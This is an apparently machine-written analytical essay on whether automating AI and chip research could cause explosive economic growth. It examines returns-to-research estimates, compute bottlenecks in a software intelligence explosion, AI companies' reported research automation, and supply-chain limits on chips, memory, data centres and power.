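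The model also leaves out what makes chip factories slow to expand. The slides by Davidson and colleagues list building time, the cost of adjusting the capital stock and learning from production experience among the omissions. When output rises in the model, buyers immediately get more chips for their money, with no wait for manufacturing equipment. Better chip designs also apply immediately to all new chips, though not to existing ones. GATE, by contrast, makes rapid expansion expensive.

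The constant fraction of output is also unrealistic, as the authors say of their investment rates. Their column cites Epoch AI figures showing that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If chips improve by 40% a year and the world economy grows by about 3%, constant spending shares would in the long run produce growth of only about 1.44 times a year. Most of the recent expansion must have come from spending a rising share of income on AI chips.

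The share of output invested in chips does not appear in the condition for explosive growth. Raising it once from 1% to 2% would double the number of chips and make any explosion happen sooner, but would not change whether one happens. But if the share kept rising as AI became more useful, computing power could grow much faster than output for many years. The model does not let the share respond to AI's usefulness, so it probably underestimates how much of the early growth could be concentrated in chips. It would overestimate this if investors cut back after a disappointing few years.

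Davidson and colleagues also note that average returns to research would rise if hardware and software, where returns are much higher, became a larger part of the economy. But falling prices could instead shrink these sectors' share of spending, as has happened with US computers since the dot-com boom.

### How far to trust the estimate for chips

The weight of 5 is based on attributing all of Moore's Law to chip researchers. In the podcast, Fradkin objected that many other people contributed to it, including the developers of design software and the makers of mobile phones. Chip companies have also produced more and more chips, and some of the improvement may have come from the scale of production rather than from research. He found it strange that a paper mainly about connections between sectors relies so much on an estimate that ignores them.

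Halperin agreed. If other sectors helped improve chips, the estimate overstates what chip researchers achieved by themselves and understates how quickly their ideas have been getting harder to find. He expects that a new estimate allowing for this would make a singularity look less likely, and said the authors should produce one next.

Faster chips also improved the tools used to design their successors, which Chan and colleagues mention as an example of a feedback loop in an earlier technology. Counting researchers leaves out this contribution. If effective research input grew by 16% a year, rather than the 8% found by counting people, *r* would be 2.5 instead of 5.

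Nobody knows the right correction, but halving the weight shows how much depends on it:

| | Weight of 5 for hardware research | Weight of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share needed in hardware research alone | 20% | 40% |
| Share needed in all four sectors | 13% | 20% |
| Total with 100% of software research and 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Total with 80% of software research and 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 1.00 |

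The slower of the two simulated explosions would be right at the edge of the threshold. With the original weight for hardware but Stockfish's returns for software, its total would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. The faster scenario is less fragile because it assumes that AI does all software research, in which case software alone contributes about 1.

If other industries contributed to Moore's Law, some of the weight that hardware research loses should probably go to them. Automating the companies that write design tools or develop new materials would then improve chips too. Fradkin's objection therefore weakens the claim that automation should concentrate on chip research more than the claim that chips are important for the acceleration.

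Another problem is that Moore's Law describes the number of transistors on a chip, whereas AI labour in the model depends on how much computing a given amount of output can buy. A new chip with twice the transistors at twice the price would keep Moore's Law going without giving buyers any more computing for their money.

In an appendix to their slides, Davidson and colleagues find no sign that the research returns behind Moore's Law have fallen over time, which is some evidence against the worry that easy improvements in chips are running out. But their finding covers the past few decades, when engineers could keep shrinking the same basic type of chip, so it is weaker evidence about a period when they might have to switch to a different one.

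Benzell raised a related problem with all the weights. Economists estimate them from decades of fairly steady growth, and an explosion would quickly take the economy far outside those conditions. Halperin replied that he has no reason to think the weights would stay the same while technology improved by ten orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper on AI research that cites the model, still lists two tasks as future work, measuring returns away from steady growth and estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a model with economic feedback loops.

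The result also depends on the form of the model's equations, not only on the numbers in them. In each research sector, the rate of progress depends on the existing level of technology raised to some power. With equations of this type, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other equations allow such growth without a singularity. If the percentage growth rate rises in line with the logarithm of the level, growth accelerates forever and eventually overtakes any exponential, but the level never becomes infinite. A forecast of a singularity in six years therefore results partly from the choice of a convenient mathematical form.

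Ord also suggests, as a second criticism, that the model could be too cautious. It measures how efficiently AI systems do research that people could also do, and doesn't allow them to become more intelligent than people. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since developers could also use AI labour to make their systems smarter. That would strengthen all the research loops, and it is unclear whether hardware would gain more than software.

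Davidson and colleagues end their slides by asking why automating agriculture did not set off an explosion, given that tractors produced more food, which could support more people, who could build better tractors. They suggest that it may have put the economy on a path towards one, since their condition concerns where growth is heading, not when an explosion would occur. They also point to stronger diminishing returns outside hardware and software, and to bottlenecks and other limits that the model does not include.

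Their column presents the results as possibilities. It describes the labour share, returns to research and the automation share as observable, but measuring them precisely enough would be hard. In the first table's economy, an error of 2.5 percentage points in AI's share of hardware research is enough to put the economy on the wrong side of the threshold. (Anton Korinek, one of the authors, did this research at the University of Virginia and has since moved to the Anthropic Institute.)

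Halperin treats the model as a mathematical fable that can clarify how the loops interact, not as a forecast of dates. In the podcast he put the chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030 at only 10 to 15%. He was fairly comfortable saying that diminishing returns are weaker in hardware and software than in other sectors, but not saying which side of the threshold the economy is on. The ranking, however, has a wide margin for error. With the other weights unchanged, the estimate for chip research would have to be five times too high before a percentage point of automation there added no more to acceleration than a percentage point in software or output.

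## Whether faster software progress reaches the economy without more chips

Software research has a weight of about 1, which would put it right at the threshold for acceleration if AI did all of it. Inputs that the four-sector model leaves out, especially the computing power that researchers need for experiments, could therefore determine whether software progress accelerates. Even if it did accelerate on the existing chips, the effect on most industries might be small.

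### The software loop on a fixed stock of chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software could plausibly accelerate without new hardware. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. When they wrote, the number was probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first AI systems able to do all AI research might need a lot of thinking time for each task, which would make the AI workforce much smaller at first, but better software would soon enlarge it.

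Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold for acceleration with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. All the doublings would then be over within 8 months of the start. The returns to research, *r*, are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

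Eth and Davidson base their estimate of *r* for real software mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the range to between 1 and 4 because Epoch's estimate leaves out gains from fine-tuning and from entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more chips every year, and researchers in this scenario would not. Both adjustments are rough guesses, and they are larger than the gap between the original estimate and 1.

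Even with an *r* below 1, software could improve very quickly over a year. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

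Eth and Davidson's approach treats a large enough number of weaker researchers as equal to one better researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of the best AI researchers. In his model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and need less compute for the tasks it already does. Without the first, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, and without the second, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

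Tadepalli estimates that the share of tasks is growing more than fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Returns for efficiency are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run.

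### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. A new training method can seem promising in theory and fail in practice, so researchers have to test it by training a model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software-led explosion.

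This shortage led Erdil and Barnett to expect any such explosion to end early. In their essay for Epoch AI, they point out that software progress and computing power for experiments have both grown faster in AI than in other software fields, each by three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments contribute to progress, but Erdil and Barnett admit it does not show how far better thinking could replace experiments.

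Whether faster software progress reaches the economy without more chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is 0.7 and each input accounts for half of research, an unlimited number of AI researchers on today's chips could do at most about five times as much research as people do now (2^(0.7/0.3)).

A fivefold increase in research would still produce a burst of progress. Suppose that *r* is 1, and that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year as research inputs tripled. If research output jumped to five times its present level and stayed there, efficiency would rise about 6.5-fold in the first year but only 1.8-fold in the second, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed the same. This calculation is only an illustration and ignores crowding, but it is roughly in line with Erdil and Barnett's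 claim that, at an elasticity of 0.7, the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

However, the 0.7 comes from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, and the ceiling changes a lot with both the elasticity and the share of research that depends on computing power:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if computing power's share is one third | If one half | If two thirds |
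|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 13 times | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 | about 210 times | 29 times | 7.2 times |

By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If computing power makes up the rest, the last column applies.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an improved algorithm made it possible to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that kind. If efficiency doubled, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Neither input would lag behind the other, and the limit on progress would rise as the software improved.

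The reply works only if researchers can learn enough from experiments at a fixed level of capability. If they have to test ideas on something close to the newest model, and developers use every efficiency gain to improve that model, each test takes as much computing power as before. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can be informative.

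Other evidence suggests that software gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An appendix illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 100 changes nothing. Raising *T* to 100 as well brings capability to 10,000. In that world, better algorithms would be useless until someone built more chips.

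Another possible explanation for these estimates is that researchers developed methods for large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. AI systems that had to work with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from what AI companies had bought. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using a lot more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

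Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, so a shortage of computing power would not stop the software loop. But the models that companies train have also grown enormously, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. The second estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods used in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

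In their model, an elasticity above 1 makes a software-led explosion possible if returns to research are high enough. Below 1, an explosion requires software progress to accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible. This second condition ignores the possibility that better software lets experiments need less compute. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

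The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year, and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers also include people who do no research.

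Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that a controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then compare their progress. It could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers or twice as much computing power, which would be far cheaper but less reliable.

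### How many AI researchers can work at once

More chips for experiments would not remove every limit on a very large AI workforce. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, points out that the standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

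Engineers with an accurate simulator of the production line could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software that helps AI agents coordinate their work. The tools available at any moment limit how much research labour an organisation can use productively. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions about explosions still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

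An *r* above 1 is therefore still necessary for a software-led explosion, but no longer sufficient. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but they also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, though he has no estimate of how quickly coordination tools improve.

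METR studied a related question by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and they don't show whether progress levelled off because too many agents got in each other's way or because a single line of research ran out of easy ideas.

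In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Part of that limit would disappear if AI systems set the tasks themselves, but Lambert expects them to have the same difficulty and predicts roughly linear progress.

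### Better algorithms and ordinary work

Software improvements can reach customers without new chips. Tadepalli's main source estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science by a factor of about 3.2 a year. After a year, a company could use the same chips to answer about 3.2 times as many questions of that difficulty. But it cannot use a chip for customers and research at the same time, and a developer trying to speed up its own progress has a reason to choose research. Answering more of the questions that AI can already handle also adds less and less to output when other work is a bottleneck. To raise output a lot, AI would have to get better at other kinds of work.

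*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, examines whether faster software progress would reach the economy without more chips. Its model centres on the "core feedback loop", in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves algorithms. The model divides AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help it improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help it produce goods and services. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the loop.

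In the four-sector model, faster software progress leaves output unchanged if nobody uses AI for other work. But companies in every industry might be eager to use AI and still gain little if it has not become much better at their work. A program can check whether a new algorithm runs faster, and AI can practise on millions of such problems. It takes longer to judge whether a negotiation or a business plan was good, and there may be much less data to learn from.

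Algorithms can improve faster and faster while AI's broad capabilities, and so its usefulness elsewhere, grow more and more slowly. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if a 1% rise in its level raises the absolute pace of improvement by more than 1%. Suppose the pace rises by 1.2%, so that the percentage growth rate rises by about 0.2%. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3%. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 0.1% for each 1% gain in efficiency.

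Even the acceleration in algorithms may not last long. Suppose developing a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Some software is also close to its limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts".

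Narrow progress might still spread. An AI system that was very good at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn new tasks from only a few examples, which would help in almost every job. But that possibility is a much weaker basis for forecasting economic growth than an estimate of *r* is.

### When sales pay for the chips

So far the stock of chips has been fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also let output pay for more computing power and data, which allows the loop to accelerate even if the algorithms alone could not sustain it. Their condition is

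*ac*/β + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *ay*(*e* + *k*)/β > 1

where β measures, as before, how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other letters are elasticities:

- *a*, *t* and *d* are the responses of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data.
- *c*, *e* and *k* are the responses of the pace of algorithmic improvement to AI capability, to computing power for experiments and to computing power for running AI researchers.
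- *y* is the response of output to AI capability.

The three terms add up what comes back from one doubling of capability. Suppose that β and *a* are both 1, *c* is 0.6, *y* is 0.3, *t* and *d* add up to 1, and *e* and *k* add up to 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

| Term | How capability feeds back into itself | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *ac*/β | More capable AI finds better algorithms | 0.60 |
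| *y*(*t* + *d*) | Higher output pays for more training compute and data | 0.30 |
| *ay*(*e* + *k*)/β | Higher output pays for more research compute, which leads to better algorithms | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The core loop returns only 0.6 of a doubling, so it would die out on a fixed stock of chips. Adding the economic loops brings the total to just above 1, so progress accelerates. The second term covers gains that don't depend on better algorithms, since a developer can also improve its models by training them on more chips and data. The condition assumes that the stocks of computing power and data eventually grow in proportion to output. If AI had no effect on output, *y* would be zero and only the first term would remain.

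"Output" in this condition can mean either GDP or the revenue of one AI company. Suppose better models raise a company's revenue from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year. The company then has three times as much income to spend on chips, but the extra $20 billion is only about 0.02% of world output, and part of it may replace what customers used to spend on other services. *y* may therefore be large for the company and close to zero for the world economy, so the loop could speed up AI progress without any visible growth in GDP.

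AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Anthropic's has grown even faster. Investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so expected sales can finance chips before the sales occur. Meanwhile, in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

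One company can get more chips by buying them at the going price or outbidding others, but the AI industry as a whole can get more only if factories make more. The company-level loop therefore explains how AI could accelerate before the wider economy does, but not how it could do so without more chips. The loop also needs customers outside the AI industry. They might be a small part of the economy, but they have to pay for the service, or investors have to believe that they will.

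### How strong the loop is now

To estimate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues go back to the core loop and leave out the economic ones. They multiply three numbers, and the result has to exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the first number is 1. The third is about 6.5, based on how scores have risen with computing power. The second has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching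 to it would have to make the company's research at least about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

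Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which gives only 2% to 4% per point by the same calculation. Researchers' pay is also only part of the cost of research, so doubling their productivity less than doubles research output. However, an average can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If AI had made staff only 1.2 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, the last 8 points would have added about 16% each.

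The threshold is just as uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. Keeping the other inputs the same gives these results:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown more than threefold a year since AI companies began using coding agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again. The third number is also uncertain because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as extra computing power does, which Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale call into question. Adding the economic loops would lower the threshold by an unknown amount.

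In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is more useful for showing which measurements are missing than for showing that the loop is still too weak.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Companies have published several figures on AI's part in their research, and nearly all the figures have risen quickly. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI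 said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI may write longer programs or programs that nobody would otherwise have written. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on AI help, not what it gets in return, and a 100-fold increase could have started from almost nothing. The increase still suggests that OpenAI's managers think AI help with research is worth the chips it uses.

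Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research on models AI does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided this research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check whether the remaining tasks are the ones that limit progress.

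None of these figures measures how much more research a company gets done because its latest model is one point better than the last. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to run a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others and compares what they achieve.

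## How far chip production depends on the rest of the economy

For a company to get twice as many AI chips, other companies have to make twice as many wafers, memory chips and packages, and someone has to build and power the data centres that run the chips. The four-sector model leaves out these steps, because buyers in it can turn general output into chips as easily as into bread. In practice, growth could stay concentrated in chips only as long as an economy of roughly today's size can supply what the chip industry needs.

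### From a design to a running chip

NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Google design most of the leading AI chips, using software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC prints most of these designs onto silicon wafers. To print the finest features, it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Each processor also needs fast memory beside it, and a packaging plant joins the two. The finished packages go into servers in data centres, which need cooling, transformers and a lot of electricity.

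| Step | Main companies | Rough delay | What AI could do without robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Google | Months to a few years | Most of the work |
| Lithography and other equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | A year or more per order | Design machines, diagnose faults |
| Wafers and chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR | Years for a new plant | Propose materials for laboratories to test |
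| Fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 1.5 to 4 years | Plan construction, reduce defects |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 1.5 to 4 years | Plan construction, reduce defects |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | A year or more for a new plant | Improve layouts and testing |
| Data centres | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | 1 to 3 years | Design buildings, prepare permits |
| Electricity | Utilities, makers of turbines and transformers | Up to 5 years or more | Study grid connections, prepare permits |

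The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much AI labour would speed up each step. Design is the only step where AI could do nearly everything without new machines or more people on site.

AI could still get more out of existing fabs, where machines already do most of the handling. If 80% of the chips on a wafer work, eliminating every defect would yield a quarter more working chips from the same equipment. But that gain comes only once, and some steps have few defects left to eliminate. TSMC's yield in advanced packaging is already above 98%, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC is also converting equipment for its older 5-nanometre process to support the 3-nanometre one, which adds 3-nanometre capacity without a new building.

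New equipment spreads slowly even after it has been designed. At the end of 2023, ASML shipped the first parts of a "High-NA" lithography machine, which can print finer features. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from the same call that TSMC plans to start using such machines in 2030, when its chairman expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

### Where the shortages are now

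When demand for chips rises faster than factories can expand, prices rise much more than output, as memory shows most clearly. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter. These figures come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* (2026). The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

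AI agents run many ordinary programs, so they need general-purpose servers with conventional memory as well as AI chips with specialised memory. A forecast that counts only AI chips would therefore leave out part of the demand. Revenue from specialised memory nearly doubled over the year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from conventional memory grew faster.

Memory suppliers expect the shortage to last. Samsung says it will be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and continue through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will open (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, 2026). However, these companies profit from the belief that memory will stay scarce. Harvard Business School professor Willy Shih, cited by TechRadar, points out that earlier memory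 booms ended when new factories opened. He expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028.

Fabs for processors are expanding too. TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years. It has added a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should start mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. Construction of its second Arizona fab is complete, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% in October but kept its investment budget at $60–64 billion. Even a large increase in that budget would have produced few extra chips before 2028.

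The supply of data centres is another limit, even for companies with money to spend. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted in the third quarter of 2026 because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, although its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft then lowered its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Meta's next large sites, in Texas and Louisiana, will cost about $41 billion, and Meta expects to start leasing them only in 2028 and 2029.

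Power can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from the request for a grid connection to the start of operations, compared with less than two years for plants completed in 2008. A data centre can avoid some of this wait by generating power on site, but it needs turbines or solar panels and batteries, which other buyers also want. AI could do the engineering studies and paperwork faster, but electricians would still have to install the equipment and officials would still have to approve it.

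### Taking inputs from other users

These shortages support Erdil and Barnett's view that AI could speed up chip production only if companies used it widely along the supply chain, and probably beyond it. A chip boom would then soon require booms in machinery, construction and energy.

The counterargument is that a small sector can first draw inputs away from other users. If AI uses 1% of some input, it can increase its use tenfold by outbidding other users and still leave them with 91% of what they had before.

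Something like this is already happening with memory. Global smartphone shipments fell by 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million. TechRadar attributes the pressure on both markets to competition with AI data centres for fab capacity. Retail phone prices have risen by about 20% this year. Samsung made a record profit overall, but its phone division lost about 600 billion won because of the cost of memory. So AI spending has raised prices for other buyers and has probably displaced some of their purchases. Phones and home computers are mostly consumer goods, though, so this is weaker evidence that AI is displacing other companies' investment.

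Outbidding other buyers works less well for specialised inputs. Chipmakers already buy every extreme-ultraviolet machine that ASML makes, so they can't take any from another industry. They can switch some machines from phone chips to AI chips, but after that ASML has to produce more. AI still uses only a small share of the economy's electricity, concrete and electricians, so it can bid much more of these away from other users.

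The specialised suppliers do not necessarily need the whole economy to grow. ASML and its own suppliers are small compared with world industry, so they too could hire engineers and buy machine tools away from other firms. But they need time to train people, build workshops and test equipment. The two sides of the argument therefore apply to different periods. For the next few years, the specialised suppliers limit how fast chip production can grow, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. If the boom lasted much longer, general inputs such as power would start to run short as well.

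### When the sector stops being small

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by a Financial Times count, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their October guidance at $720–740 billion and their third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

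If the total kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund projected that 2026 GDP would be about $32 trillion in the United States and $124 trillion worldwide. If US GDP grew by 4.5% a year in dollar terms, $7 trillion would be about 19% of it in 2030, close to the share the country now spends on all investment.

Analysts expect slower growth. Their consensus forecast for the four companies' capital spending in 2027 is $1.04 trillion, according to a note from the bank Jefferies reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That is about 42% above the 2026 guidance. The table shows what happens if both growth rates continue and world GDP rises by 5% a year, including inflation.

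| Year | Spending if it grows 77% a year | Share of world GDP | Spending if it grows 42% a year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | $1.5 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.7% | $3.0 trillion | 2.0% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 13% | $6.0 trillion | 3.6% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 38% | $12 trillion | 6.6% |
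| 2036 | $219 trillion | 108% | $24 trillion | 12% |

The bottom row shows that 77% growth can't last ten years unless the world economy grows much faster than it does today. The practical limit would come earlier, because the world invests only roughly a quarter of its GDP, and that includes all its housing, roads and factories. If AI could take at most 10% of GDP, or about two fifths of that investment, AI spending would reach the limit between 2031 and 2032 on the faster path and between 2035 and 2036 on the slower one. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the world economy.

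The 10% limit is a guess, but it does not affect the date much, and it matters less than the growth rate. Doubling the limit to 20% delays the date by about 16 months on the faster path and by a little over two years on the slower one.

Counting other companies' spending would bring the date forward. Oracle expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, and the table leaves out Chinese companies. On the other hand, some of the four companies' spending goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

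Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many chips the companies get. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta attributed an earlier increase in its 2026 forecast partly to higher component prices. If the prices of everything the companies buy had risen by 30%, spending growth of 77% would mean only 36% more equipment. As long as better chips provide more computing power per dollar, however, computing power could keep growing quickly even after spending stops rising as a share of GDP.

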